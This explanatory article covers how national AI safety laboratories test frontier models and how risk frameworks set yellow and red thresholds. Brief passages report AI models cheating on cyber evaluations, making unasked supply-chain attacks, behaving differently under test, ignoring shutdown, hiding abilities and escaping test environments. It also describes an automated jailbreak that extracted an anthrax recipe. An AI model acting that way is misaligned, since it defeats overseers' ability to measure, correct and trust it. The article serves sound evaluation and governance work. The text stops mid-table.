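# How national AI laboratories evaluate frontier models and set risk frameworks

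## Which national laboratories test frontier AI

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. The same model can draft a letter, write software and answer questions about virology without being built specifically for any of those tasks. Every major release raises the level of capability that counts as frontier. A model that met it in 2023 is far behind today, so anyone who tests frontier models has to keep starting again with new ones.

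Since late 2023, several governments have set up or backed laboratories that test frontier AI models for danger. Most are small government institutes, though a few are state-backed or academic research laboratories. They check whether a model can help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons, whether it can manipulate people, and whether it might escape human control. Several also write risk frameworks or advise the people who do. A risk framework lists the risks to watch, the level of each that triggers action, and the action to take.

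Frontier models need testing because their abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data, rather than being programmed one by one, so developers find out what a model can do largely by trying it. In 2023 a handful of companies had this knowledge. That year Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, met the heads of OpenAI (Sam Altman), Anthropic (Dario Amodei) and Google DeepMind (Demis Hassabis) in Downing Street. "The pace of development was surprising even to them," Sunak recalled in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), adding that companies "can't be left to mark their own homework".

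Governments had no agency for testing frontier AI like those they have for testing cars. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, draws a comparison with US government researchers who crash cars with dummies inside into walls, share the data and use it to set national standards. In November 2023, Sunak announced a British AI institute at a summit of world leaders at Bletchley Park. The United States announced its own the same week, and leading American developers voluntarily agreed to share details of their models with it.

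### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability evaluation measures the best performance a tester can get from a model on a hard task. The tester supplies tools and counts the successes. One test at the UK institute simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, models from Anthropic and OpenAI completed it much faster, according to The New York Times. Success is fairly solid evidence of ability, but failure is harder to interpret because the model may lack the skill or the tester may have given it too little time or the wrong tools.

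A propensity evaluation measures what a model tends to do when it has a choice. The tester gives the model an ordinary task in a setting where a harmful shortcut is available but not requested, and counts how often the model takes it. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported on its *Blog* that, in simulations of this kind, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised attacks on a software supply chain (the outside code that other programs depend on) more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The weakness of such tests is that a model may recognise the simulation and behave differently in it, a problem the institute also researches.

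Laboratories need to test both what a model can do and what it does unasked. A model that can write an attack but does so only on request is dangerous mainly when a malicious user has access to it, and filters or restricted access may contain that danger. If the model launches attacks unasked, screening users will not help much. The two measurements also interfere with each other, because a model that cheats on a capability test can earn a score for a skill it does not have. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

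Testers also attack safeguards, such as refusal training and filters, which are meant to stop a capable model from being used for harm. Reporters from The New York Times watched four experts at the UK institute ask a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax. It refused at first, but the experts then ran an algorithm that sent thousands of automated prompts, and the chatbot eventually produced a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. The same team needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot. These results measure how well the safeguards hold, which can change with the next software update even if the model's underlying ability stays the same.

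### The UK AI Security Institute

The laboratories differ most in the roles their governments give them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds security threats and advises ministers. The US centre develops voluntary standards and is industry's contact in the federal government, while the EU AI Office is a regulator. Shanghai AI Laboratory is a research laboratory that builds models as well as testing them, so it does not fit any of these roles well.

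AISI dates from the Bletchley summit of November 2023 and was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when it became the AI Security Institute. Adam Beaumont, then its director, linked the change to a "clearer, more focused remit" (Beaumont, 2025, *Our 2025 year in review*). The remit is still wide, and the institute's *About* page lists research on cyber misuse, safeguards, persuasion and the resilience of society, as well as on whether models behave as intended, whether people can control them if they do not, and whether they could copy themselves or carry out AI research alone. AISI, a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests leading models before and after release, informs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and works with the national security agencies.

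AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot stop a company from releasing a model, but it can tell the company and the government what it found. Accounts differ on how much access it has to information inside the companies. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the top models, whereas AISI describes "privileged access to their development approaches". Both accounts may be partly right, since cooperation is voluntary and AISI's access probably varies by company and project.

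AISI hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, had more than 30 people on its technical team by May 2024, and now has over 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams. Many come from the companies whose models they test. Salaries below the senior level go up to £145,000, far less than the same people could earn at an AI developer. The New York Times found that some had turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what they called a "tour of duty". The government gives AISI £66 million a year and priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

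Beaumont writes that by the end of 2025 AISI had tested more than 30 models and had drawn two years of results together in a *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It had also published a study of AI persuasion in *Science* with over 76,000 participants. AISI gives away Inspect, its set of tools for running evaluations, which other governments, companies and universities now use. Laboratories with the same tools can at least run the same test, which matters when comparing their results. AISI keeps a good deal of its research private, sharing it only with certain agencies and companies.

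On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had the institute publish the letter as de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. In the transcript, which the MP Liam Byrne posted as Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the directors describe themselves as "highly uncertain" but believe that AI capabilities could grow faster than the ability to oversee and control them. In the letter they also describe "significant limitations" in current safety methods and say there is no reliable proof that these methods will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

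Burnham's response took AISI somewhat beyond its advisory role. According to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), AISI will publish details of new international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered the institute's expertise to other countries. Until then, standards had been more the responsibility of the American centre.

### The US centre at NIST

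The American counterpart has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. In June 2025 the Trump administration reorganised it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). At the end of September 2026, President Trump said he would officially rename artificial intelligence "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Lawler's *Trump and CEOs try to shed AI's toxic branding* (2026) describes the label as part of a campaign by Trump and technology executives to improve the technology's image. Within two weeks of Trump's announcement, the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The "super intelligence" in its name refers to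 the same commercial models that the centre tested before.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page sets out the centre's mandate. CAISSI is industry's main contact in the US government for testing. It helps companies develop voluntary standards, signs voluntary agreements with developers, and leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. It is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. The page's examples do not include loss of human control, which is a large part of AISI's research.

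CAISI also has duties that AISI does not. It assesses foreign adversaries' AI systems, looking for backdoors (hidden ways to make a model misbehave) and foreign influence, and tracks how widely other countries adopt those systems. It also represents American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" and works for US dominance of international standards. Being both a tester and an advocate does not necessarily bias its results, but it gives a foreign government reason to look closely at the method when reading a CAISI report on a Chinese model.

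In its earlier years the centre often worked with AISI. The two tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, and published the results in November and December 2024. In 2026 CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, and worked with AISI on a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. By November 2026 it had stopped publishing its research. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) had already discussed the halt in June.

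CAISI's leadership has been unsettled. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director, but changed its mind during onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The job went to Chris Fall, who resigned three months later (Axios, 2026, *Scoop*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting head (MeriTalk, *CAISI director Chris Fall stepping down*). The centre still had no permanent head in November.

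### Shanghai AI Laboratory and its partners

Shanghai AI Laboratory opened in 2020 as a state-backed research centre, three years before governments began founding AI safety institutes. In 2024 its director, Zhou Bowen, proposed a "45-degree law", the idea that safety should rise in proportion to capability, like a 45-degree line on a graph of the two. The laboratory turned the idea into a programme called SafeWork, which includes a framework for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. It wrote the framework with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance. A technical report published alongside the framework in July 2025 applied it to 18 models. These details come from Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025). Concordia AI knows the work well but is less able to judge it impartially, because it is the laboratory's partner.

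The laboratory also makes models. SafeWork includes SafeWork-R1, a reasoning model that handles both images and text and whose training rewards safe behaviour, and the laboratory has released a family of general models under the name Intern. By Sunak's standard, the laboratory is marking its own homework, at least when it tests its own models. But a laboratory that trains models can see how a dangerous ability develops and try a remedy during training, which AISI can do with a company's model only if the company cooperates. The conflict of interest is also limited, since most of the leading models come from other developers.

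Another Chinese body, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), presents itself abroad as the counterpart of the safety institutes. This coalition of leading institutions first appeared at the AI Action Summit in France in February 2025. In July 2025, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, said that several institutions had set it up "with the support of the government". Concordia AI notes that this was the first public confirmation of official backing.

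That same month, CnAISDA released an updated set of voluntary safety commitments at its first major public event, with 22 companies signed up. The companies promise, among other things, to have safety teams, conduct safety testing and be transparent about their models. Concordia AI considers their disclosures about how they do this still "relatively generic". Judging by this record, CnAISDA convenes and represents Chinese institutions, while testing happens in places like the Shanghai laboratory.

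### The EU AI Office and the smaller institutes

The European Commission set up its AI Office in 2024, with plans for more than 140 staff. The office enforces the parts of the EU's AI Act that apply to general-purpose models. It can require information from developers and evaluate models itself or through outside experts. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies that break the rules. If AISI finds a hole in a model's safeguards, the developer decides whether to fix it. The AI Office can use a similar finding as evidence in an enforcement case, so companies have more reason to contest it and to be careful about what information they volunteer.

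Most of the other institutes are younger or smaller and have no power to compel anyone. Many of them meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (the Network), which began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes.

| Country | Body | Start | Home and role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | February 2024 | Part of a government technology agency; writes guides to evaluation |
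| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | May 2024 | University centre at Nanyang Technological University; research and testing methods |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Government institute that also funds academic research; C$50 million over five years |
| Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | November 2024 | Part of a state electronics research institute; testing and research |
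| Kenya | Government representatives | November 2024 | Founding member of the Network, without a dedicated testing institute at that time |
| France | INESIA | Early 2025 | Coordinates existing state bodies for cybersecurity, computing research and measurement |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Early 2025 | Hub for work at universities and research institutes |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | 2026 | Government institute; tests models and advises ministers and regulators |

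France and India formed their institutes by coordinating existing teams instead of building new laboratories. This is cheap and quick, but each team keeps its other duties. Australia followed the British example more directly. Jade Leung, then AISI's chief technology officer, travelled there in 2025 to meet government leaders, and in May 2026 the two institutes agreed to share research and work together on evaluation methods. Olivia Shen of the United States Studies Centre in Sydney, who helped organise the visit, told The New York Times that AISI had become a template for others.

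### Money and independence

The US centre receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the annual budget of its British counterpart, AISI, according to an Associated Press story on ABC News. That ratio fits AISI's own figure of £66 million, so it probably leaves out the £120 million that the Treasury announced in October. The New York Times compares the same $10 million with £360 million for AISI, but the larger sum must cover several years. Canada's centre gets C$50 million over five years, or about US$7 million a year. The United States has most of the leading developers but spends only a little more on its testing centre than Canada does. The $10 million somewhat understates American effort, because the centre works with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, which have their own budgets.

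The same Associated Press story raised a question about who directs the centre. Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said that CAISSI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a similar account from the news site The Information, that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, who runs its science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official blamed coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, but both describe CAISSI staff reporting to the White House.

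Critics told the Associated Press they feared that the White House might politicise decisions on issues from cybersecurity to bioweapons, and that the centre's findings could be altered or toned down to please the technology industry. Others replied that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. The British case gives this reply some support, since AISI has been close to the prime minister from the start and has not lacked funds. Leung worked full-time as both the prime minister's AI adviser and AISI's chief technology officer until the end of September 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

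But AISI publishes many of its results, so outsiders can compare what it found with what ministers say. With CAISSI's reports no longer public, nobody outside the government could tell whether someone had softened a finding, and that seems a more serious problem than the reporting line. The promised benefit had not arrived by November either, when the centre's allocation was still $10 million.

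## Writing a risk framework: from threats to thresholds

A laboratory that tests a model for danger should decide beforehand which results would count as dangerous. Otherwise, anyone who wants the model released can explain away a bad score. A risk framework records that decision. Companies wrote the first ones. Anthropic and OpenAI published theirs in late 2023, according to *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body.

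Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI followed in July 2025 with version 1.0 of their Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It covers the whole process from listing risks to deciding on release, and the laboratory has published two rounds of tests under it, so it is a good case to follow step by step. The two organisations have since written version 2.0. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI added a companion, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), for models whose parameters anyone can download and run.

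### Listing the risks

The Shanghai framework sorts severe risks into misuse, accidents, loss of control and systemic risks (those that come from many systems acting together). Shanghai AI Lab's first technical report, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), covers seven narrower areas, which the laboratory chose because they could escalate quickly, severely harm society and reach unusually far.

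| Risk area | What the laboratory tested in 2025 | Updated in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Solving hacking puzzles; turning a software flaw into a working attack | Yes |
| Biological and chemical risks | Finding errors in laboratory protocols; hazardous knowledge and the willingness to share it | No |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Shifting the opinions of people or other models in conversation | Yes |
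| Strategic deception and scheming | Lying under pressure; deliberately underperforming in a test | Yes |
| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Appearing to follow the developer's goal while pursuing another | Yes |
| Self-replication | Copying itself to other machines without supervision | Yes |
| Collusion | Several agents committing fraud together | No |

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) updated five of the seven areas in February 2026, leaving out collusion and biological and chemical risks. The biological and chemical omission is more awkward because in 2025 the laboratory could not rule out that most models had reached the warning level in that area, and it called for detailed threat modelling before anyone drew firmer conclusions.

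A risk that a framework leaves out may never be tested for. Tse and colleagues omit loss of control and systemic risks from their open-weight companion because they see no substantial evidence that releasing a model's weights makes those risks worse than selling access to it. They intend to add them if such evidence appears. This is a reasonable rule for a companion document, since the main framework still covers both. But it places the burden of proof on those who expect the harm, and evidence that developers have lost control of a model may come too late to be useful.

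### Writing threat scenarios

"Cyber offence" is too broad to test. It covers both a spy agency looking for secrets and a teenager with a chatbot, who need very different things from a model. Testers therefore write threat scenarios, which describe concretely who or what causes a harm, with which AI ability, and in which setting. The Shanghai framework breaks each scenario down with what it calls E-T-C analysis.

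- **E, the deployment environment,** is the setting in which the model runs. It includes the industry, the users, the rules that apply, the infrastructure connected to the model and the people who can supervise it.
- **T, the threat source,** is whoever or whatever sets off the harm. This may be a criminal, but it may also be an operator's mistake, a faulty connection to other software or the model's own misaligned behaviour.
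- **C, the enabling capability,** is the ability that makes the harm possible if no safeguard gets in the way. Testers look especially for bottleneck capabilities, the ones without which the scenario fails.

Separating the three is useful because a model can become more dangerous without changing. A model that finds software flaws is useful inside a bank's test system, but the same model carries a different risk when it has access to the bank's live payment network.

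For open-weight models, Tse and colleagues divide potential misusers into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams, and well-resourced actors comparable to an AI developer. Only the stronger groups can retrain a large model to remove its safeguards, but once one of them posts the retrained model, ordinary users can download it. Assessors who dismiss ordinary users because they cannot retrain a model would miss this risk.

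Tse and colleagues also add a fourth letter, R, for societal resilience, meaning how well a society withstands and recovers from the harm. For example, a model's biological knowledge is less dangerous if every company that makes DNA to order screens its orders. The first three factors determine how much risk a release creates, and R determines how much of that risk a society can absorb. The same model may therefore be acceptable in one country and too dangerous in another. This is sensible for a service that a company can switch on country by country. But an open-weight release reaches every country on the same day, so if the idea were applied strictly, the limit would have to suit the least prepared country.

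### Choosing what to measure

Testers can turn a scenario into a test once they know how much of the work the human does. In cybersecurity, Liu and colleagues distinguish uplift, where the model helps a person attack better, from autonomy, where the model runs the attack. To test uplift, they use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the player breaks into a system to find a hidden string of text. Each puzzle isolates a skill that an attacker might want help with. To test autonomy, they give an agent a realistic network and see whether it can complete a whole attack, from scouting the target to achieving its aim, because an agent may have every separate skill and still fail to get from one step to the next.

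Tests do not always match their scenarios this well. For uncontrolled AI research and development, the obvious worry is a model that improves other models without supervision. The 2025 test instead checked whether a model secretly pursued a goal of its own. The result doesn't show whether a model can do dangerous research, since an honest model could be capable of it and a deceptive one incapable. In 2026, Liu and colleagues added experiments with agents that build up their own memories and tools, which seem closer to the scenario.

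Testers must also choose which version of the model to measure. If the model is hosted, meaning it stays on the developer's computers, they can test it as customers will use it, with its refusals and filters in place. If it is open-weight, Tse and colleagues want testers to measure what a capable attacker could get out of it after retraining. Ordinary questions and answers show only the minimum such an attacker could achieve, so testers need to tamper with the model themselves. Tse and colleagues also call for repeat tests after any material change in training data, methods, architecture, tools or the form of release, since a developer could otherwise keep citing results from an outdated version.

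### Red lines, yellow lines and the 45-degree law

The thresholds come from Zhou Bowen's 45-degree law, which the laboratory writes as the "AI-45° Law". The angle is more a metaphor than a measurement, because capability and safety have no common unit and rescaling either axis of the graph changes the slope. The line's upward direction is still meaningful, since the law requires safety to improve as capability does. In 2025, however, the laboratory found that newer models scored gradually worse on safety in cyber offence, persuasion and collusion.

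The Shanghai framework uses two lines to determine when a developer should stop, which the law alone does not specify. A red line marks an intolerable outcome, and a yellow line is an early warning that a model is approaching it. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), the paper that set out the idea, proposes only basic testing for models below the yellow line and more rigorous assurance for models above it. The technical report ties yellow lines to concrete threat scenarios. A model reaches a yellow line when tests suggest that it could carry out its role in a scenario that leads to the red line.

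Two lines are better than one because a red line is often impossible to test directly. A laboratory can't let a model help cause an epidemic to see whether it would, so it can instead test whether the model corrects mistakes in a harmless laboratory protocol, and put the yellow line there. However, it remains a matter of opinion how close a model that passes this test is to being able to help cause an epidemic.

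The lines divide models into three zones, each with an action attached.

| Zone | Action for models in general | Action for open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Routine deployment with continuous monitoring | Full release, with documentation and monitoring through whatever feedback is available |
| Yellow | Stronger safeguards and controlled deployment | Staged release, or access for vetted users only |
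| Red | Suspend development, deployment or both until the risk is under control | Suspend release and evaluate again |

Most of the practical difference between the columns is in the yellow zone. There, version 2.0 of the Shanghai framework relies on checking customers' identities, restricting the model's inputs and outputs, and supervising where it runs. These measures work only while the developer controls access to the model. Once someone downloads it, only its training protects against misuse, and attackers can often undo safety training with a few harmful examples. Tse and colleagues conclude that a given level of capability should trigger action sooner in an open-weight model than in a hosted one.

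They cite Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example of a staged release. Vetted security partners tested the model first, then Z.AI offered wider access through its own service, and it published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The example presents Z.AI favourably, and the company helped to write the document, but it shows a middle course between publishing weights immediately and never publishing them. If an open-weight model is found to belong in the red zone after release, it cannot be recalled. The remaining options are measures outside the model, such as strengthening the defences of likely targets.

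### An illustration: a novice attacks a water utility

The following example is hypothetical, and its numbers don't come from any laboratory's framework. Suppose the threat scenario is that a novice uses an AI agent to attack a small utility. The environment is a town's water company with an old remote-access server, a part-time technician and nobody watching the network at night. The threat source is a person with no hacking experience who wants a ransom and can copy published tricks for getting around a model's refusals. The enabling capability is the agent's ability to find the server, exploit a known flaw in it, move from the office computers to those that control the pumps, and then stop the pumps. The bottleneck is probably recovery from errors, because a novice cannot tell the agent what went wrong.

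To test for this, testers build a copy of the utility's network with simulated pumps and no internet connection. They give the agent one plain request, of the kind an untrained person would write, and do not help it afterwards. They could also measure uplift by asking one group of untrained volunteers to try the same task with the agent and another to try it with a search engine and existing tools.

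The yellow line could be set at one attempt in 60 in which the agent reaches the control computers. The number of attempts matters because a small test can easily miss the ability. If the agent's true success rate is one in 20, the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent, and the laboratory would probably report that the model cannot reach the computers. With 60 attempts, the chance of missing the ability falls to about 5 per cent.

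A model crosses the red line if a novice can use it to cut off a town's water. Testers could approximate this by checking whether an agent stops the simulated pumps in half of its attempts against a network with ordinary defences, while the model's safeguards are on and the novice is using published tricks. If the model crossed the yellow line, the developer would check customers' identities, block the agent from scanning strangers' networks and warn utilities. The developer would stop the release if the model crossed the red line.

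Changing one part of the threat model moves the thresholds. If the developer publishes the weights, one expert can remove the refusals and share the modified model with novices, so the safeguards should no longer count in the model's favour. If utilities can run their pumps by hand, a successful intrusion does less damage and the red line can be somewhat higher.

### Who sets the threshold, and whom it binds

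Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI set the thresholds in their own framework, and no law requires other developers to follow them. The thresholds in Concordia AI's public risk monitor are not binding either. In August 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, announced that several models had crossed a key threshold on the monitor. Developers can treat such an announcement as a warning, but they do not have to act on it. Other governments and laboratories have divided the work differently.

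| Document | Who sets the threshold | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai framework | The laboratory and Concordia AI | No outside developer |
| EU code, Safety and Security chapter | Each developer, subject to review by the EU AI Office | Companies that sign it; the law behind it also covers those that do not |
| China's national frameworks 2.0 and 3.0 | A national standards committee sets principles for grading risks | Nobody directly, though regulators may measure companies against them |
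| AISI's research agenda | Nobody, at least in public | Nobody |
| Japanese and Singaporean testing guides | The company doing the testing | Nobody |

The EU comes closest to a binding framework. The Safety and Security chapter of its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is for developers of the most capable models. A company that signs must write its own framework and assess at least four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it must define measurable tiers, based mainly on what the model can do, including at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. It must also justify the level of risk it accepts, leave a safety margin and send the AI Office a report on the model.

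METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025) shows what such a document might look like. METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, wrote it for an imaginary developer, drawing mainly on the EU chapter, and left some sections blank for a real company to fill in. The developer therefore still chooses the threshold, as in the companies' voluntary frameworks, but a regulator with powers of its own reads the justification. Signing the EU code is voluntary, but companies that refuse still have duties under the AI Act and must show in some other way that they comply.

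China's national framework is easy to confuse with the Shanghai one because both have reached version 2.0. TC260, the country's technical committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the internet regulator, published the national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 in September 2025. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a notice from a European project that follows Chinese standards, the main changes were a finer classification of risks and new principles for grading them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that the framework is not binding but may preview technical standards and perhaps regulation. It is still worth taking seriously because, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, the regulator did not hurry to make new binding rules after those on generative AI and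 used TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence.

A year later, TC260 replaced it with the *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), in which the level of a risk depends on factors such as where people use the system, how intelligent it is and how widely they use it, and the response should match the level. The first two factors resemble E and C in the Shanghai method, but none of the three corresponds to T, so the grade depends less on who might attack. This suits a regulator responsible for systems ranging from office assistants to robots, but it gives a tester little help in designing an experiment about a particular attacker.

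Version 3.0 also treats agents as a separate category of risk and has an appendix on managing them. It describes models that ignored shutdown instructions, hid their abilities during evaluation or broke out of test environments into real systems. TC260 calls for research towards agreed criteria on catastrophic risks, which suggests it does not think such criteria exist yet.

Chinese companies have practical reasons to follow the national framework, even though it is not mandatory. In 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), an interview from Chinese state television, the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls the framework a ruler that regulators can hold up against a company. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on the website of China's national radio, Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies describes the checks that go with it: companies assess themselves, third parties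 verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

The Shanghai laboratory may also influence the national standards more directly. Zhou Bowen chairs a new working group on AI safety standards, according to issue 26 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. At its first meeting he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" and for countries to explore recognising one another's evaluation results. If Chinese standards ever adopt red and yellow lines, this group is likely to be involved.

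AISI has no equivalent document. Its research agenda sets priorities, but AISI publishes no threshold at which a model becomes too dangerous. Such a threshold would have no legal force in Britain, since AISI cannot stop a release, and publishing it might encourage developers to aim just below it. But without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a worrying result has changed the institute's advice. The international standards that the British government has promised may change this.

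The Japanese and Singaporean testing guides serve a wider group of companies, including those that build products on someone else's model. They cover faults such as harmful or invented answers and leaks of personal data, and they let each company set its own pass mark. Singapore also brings researchers together to discuss more severe risks. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) sets out research priorities instead of thresholds. Zhou Bowen and Concordia AI's Brian Tse served on the steering committee, so people behind the Shanghai framework also helped shape Singapore's priorities.

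### Are the thresholds good enough?

Much of the criticism comes from people who compare AI frameworks with risk management in older industries, as two reviews from Oxford do. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares safety frameworks with formal standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) sorts the unsolved problems by the steps of the international standard for risk management. Its contributors include people from SaferAI, a French organisation that rates developers' risk management, and from Concordia AI, one of the bodies behind the Shanghai framework.

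One complaint is that the thresholds are vague. The Shanghai green zone is for "manageable" risk, and two careful assessors could disagree about whether a given model belongs there. The newer open-weight companion, by Tse and colleagues, does not fix this. It recommends a "holistic judgment" across environment, threat source, capability and resilience, with no separate test for each. This avoids false precision, but a developer under commercial pressure can usually reach the judgment it wants.

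SaferAI's approach, which borrows from aviation, nuclear power and banking, starts with the developer stating the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity of harm. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains how this limit leads to paired thresholds. A key risk indicator, such as a score on a hacking test, measures how dangerous the model has become. A key control indicator, such as the share of attacks that a filter must stop, sets how good the safeguards must be at that score. The developer must then use a risk model to show that the pair keeps the remaining risk below the stated limit. The Shanghai zones attach stronger safeguards to the yellow zone but don't specify a level that anyone can check.

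In the water utility example, suppose a government will accept one successful attack a year and expects 200 novices to try. The success rate per attempt must then be below 0.5 per cent. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 600 attempts with no successes. If 2,000 novices try, the acceptable rate falls to 0.05 per cent and testers need about 6,000 such attempts. Running 6,000 attempts is expensive but possible. Knowing whether 200 or 2,000 people will try is much harder, and testers cannot find this out by testing the model.

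A test score is only weakly linked to actual harm because it describes the model, while harm also depends on how many people attack, how determined they are and how well their targets have prepared. Evaluators could close part of this gap now by comparing a model with what attackers already have. A model that only repeats what a search engine finds adds little danger, even if its score looks alarming. Yet Tse and colleagues note that most evaluations still don't make this comparison systematically.

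Defenders of the present frameworks reply that early thresholds must rely on judgement. Aviation has decades of accident records, whereas the Frontier Model Forum stresses that AI frameworks must prepare for capabilities and risks that have not emerged yet. A precise probability for an event that has never happened may be only a guess, and so would most of the inputs to the water utility calculation. The Forum represents the developers, who benefit from flexible thresholds, but its point is still a good one.

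The reply justifies using judgement to set a threshold, but not leaving people unsure whether a model has crossed it. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), an expert report with contributors from Chinese companies, Cambridge and SaferAI, recommends setting capability thresholds before deployment where the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. A laboratory can do this without knowing the probability of a disaster. It can publish the task, the number of attempts, the tools allowed and the score that triggers action, and explain why it chose them. Critics could then dispute the score, and the developer would find it harder to change after seeing the result.

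## Getting access to the models

A laboratory can run only the tests that its access to a model allows, even if a risk framework calls for others. Companies own nearly all frontier models and keep the strongest ones on their own computers. A tester's findings therefore depend on which version the company provides, how early, and for how long.

### Levels of access

Most outside testers start with the public interface, the same website or API that customers use. It shows what an ordinary user can get from a model with its safeguards on, and anyone with an account can repeat the test. But it is a poor way to measure the model's full ability, because when a model won't write code to attack a server, the tester cannot tell whether it lacks the skill or was trained to refuse. The company can also log the questions, which is awkward for government testers whose questions draw on secret intelligence.

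When a developer supplies an early version of a model before release, the tester can report weaknesses in time for the developer to fix them. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, the AI Security Institute's account of its first year, explains that the institute also tests models after release, to see how they perform in ordinary use and to have a baseline for the next model. The later test also covers any changes the developer has made since handing over the early version.

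The length of access also affects how thorough the testing can be. The AI Security Institute (AISI) sorts its tests into tiers by effort. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they reveal something worrying, testers spend another week or two on hand-tuned prompts, new attacks and some probing by experts. The most thorough tier takes several weeks and can include trials with human volunteers. A company that offers ten days of access will therefore probably get little more than the automated tests, and AISI has low confidence that those show the most a model can do.

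Testing a version without safeguards removes the doubt about refusals. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI tested the hacking skills of Claude Mythos 5 in 2026 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on general-release models. Such a test comes close to showing what someone who had stolen the model or defeated its safeguards could do with it, but it overstates what an ordinary customer could do. Testers who do not get this version have to break the safeguards themselves, which takes up part of their few weeks of testing.

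Visible reasoning is useful mainly for propensity evaluations. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, but developers often show customers only a summary. A tester with the full text can check whether a model identified the task as a possible test, or reached the right answer by cheating. The text is imperfect evidence because it can leave out something that affected the model's behavior.

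Testers have the most freedom when they can download a model's weights. They can retrain the model, remove its refusals, examine its internal activity and run as many attempts as their computers allow, and the company cannot change the model during testing. But they must keep their copy secure. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, told The Guardian that the companies themselves could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models (Butcher, 2026, *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*). A copy of an unreleased model at a government laboratory would be another target. Theft matters little for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

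### Agreements, laws and downloads

| Laboratory | Route to the models | What it can test | What could close the route |
|---|---|---|---|
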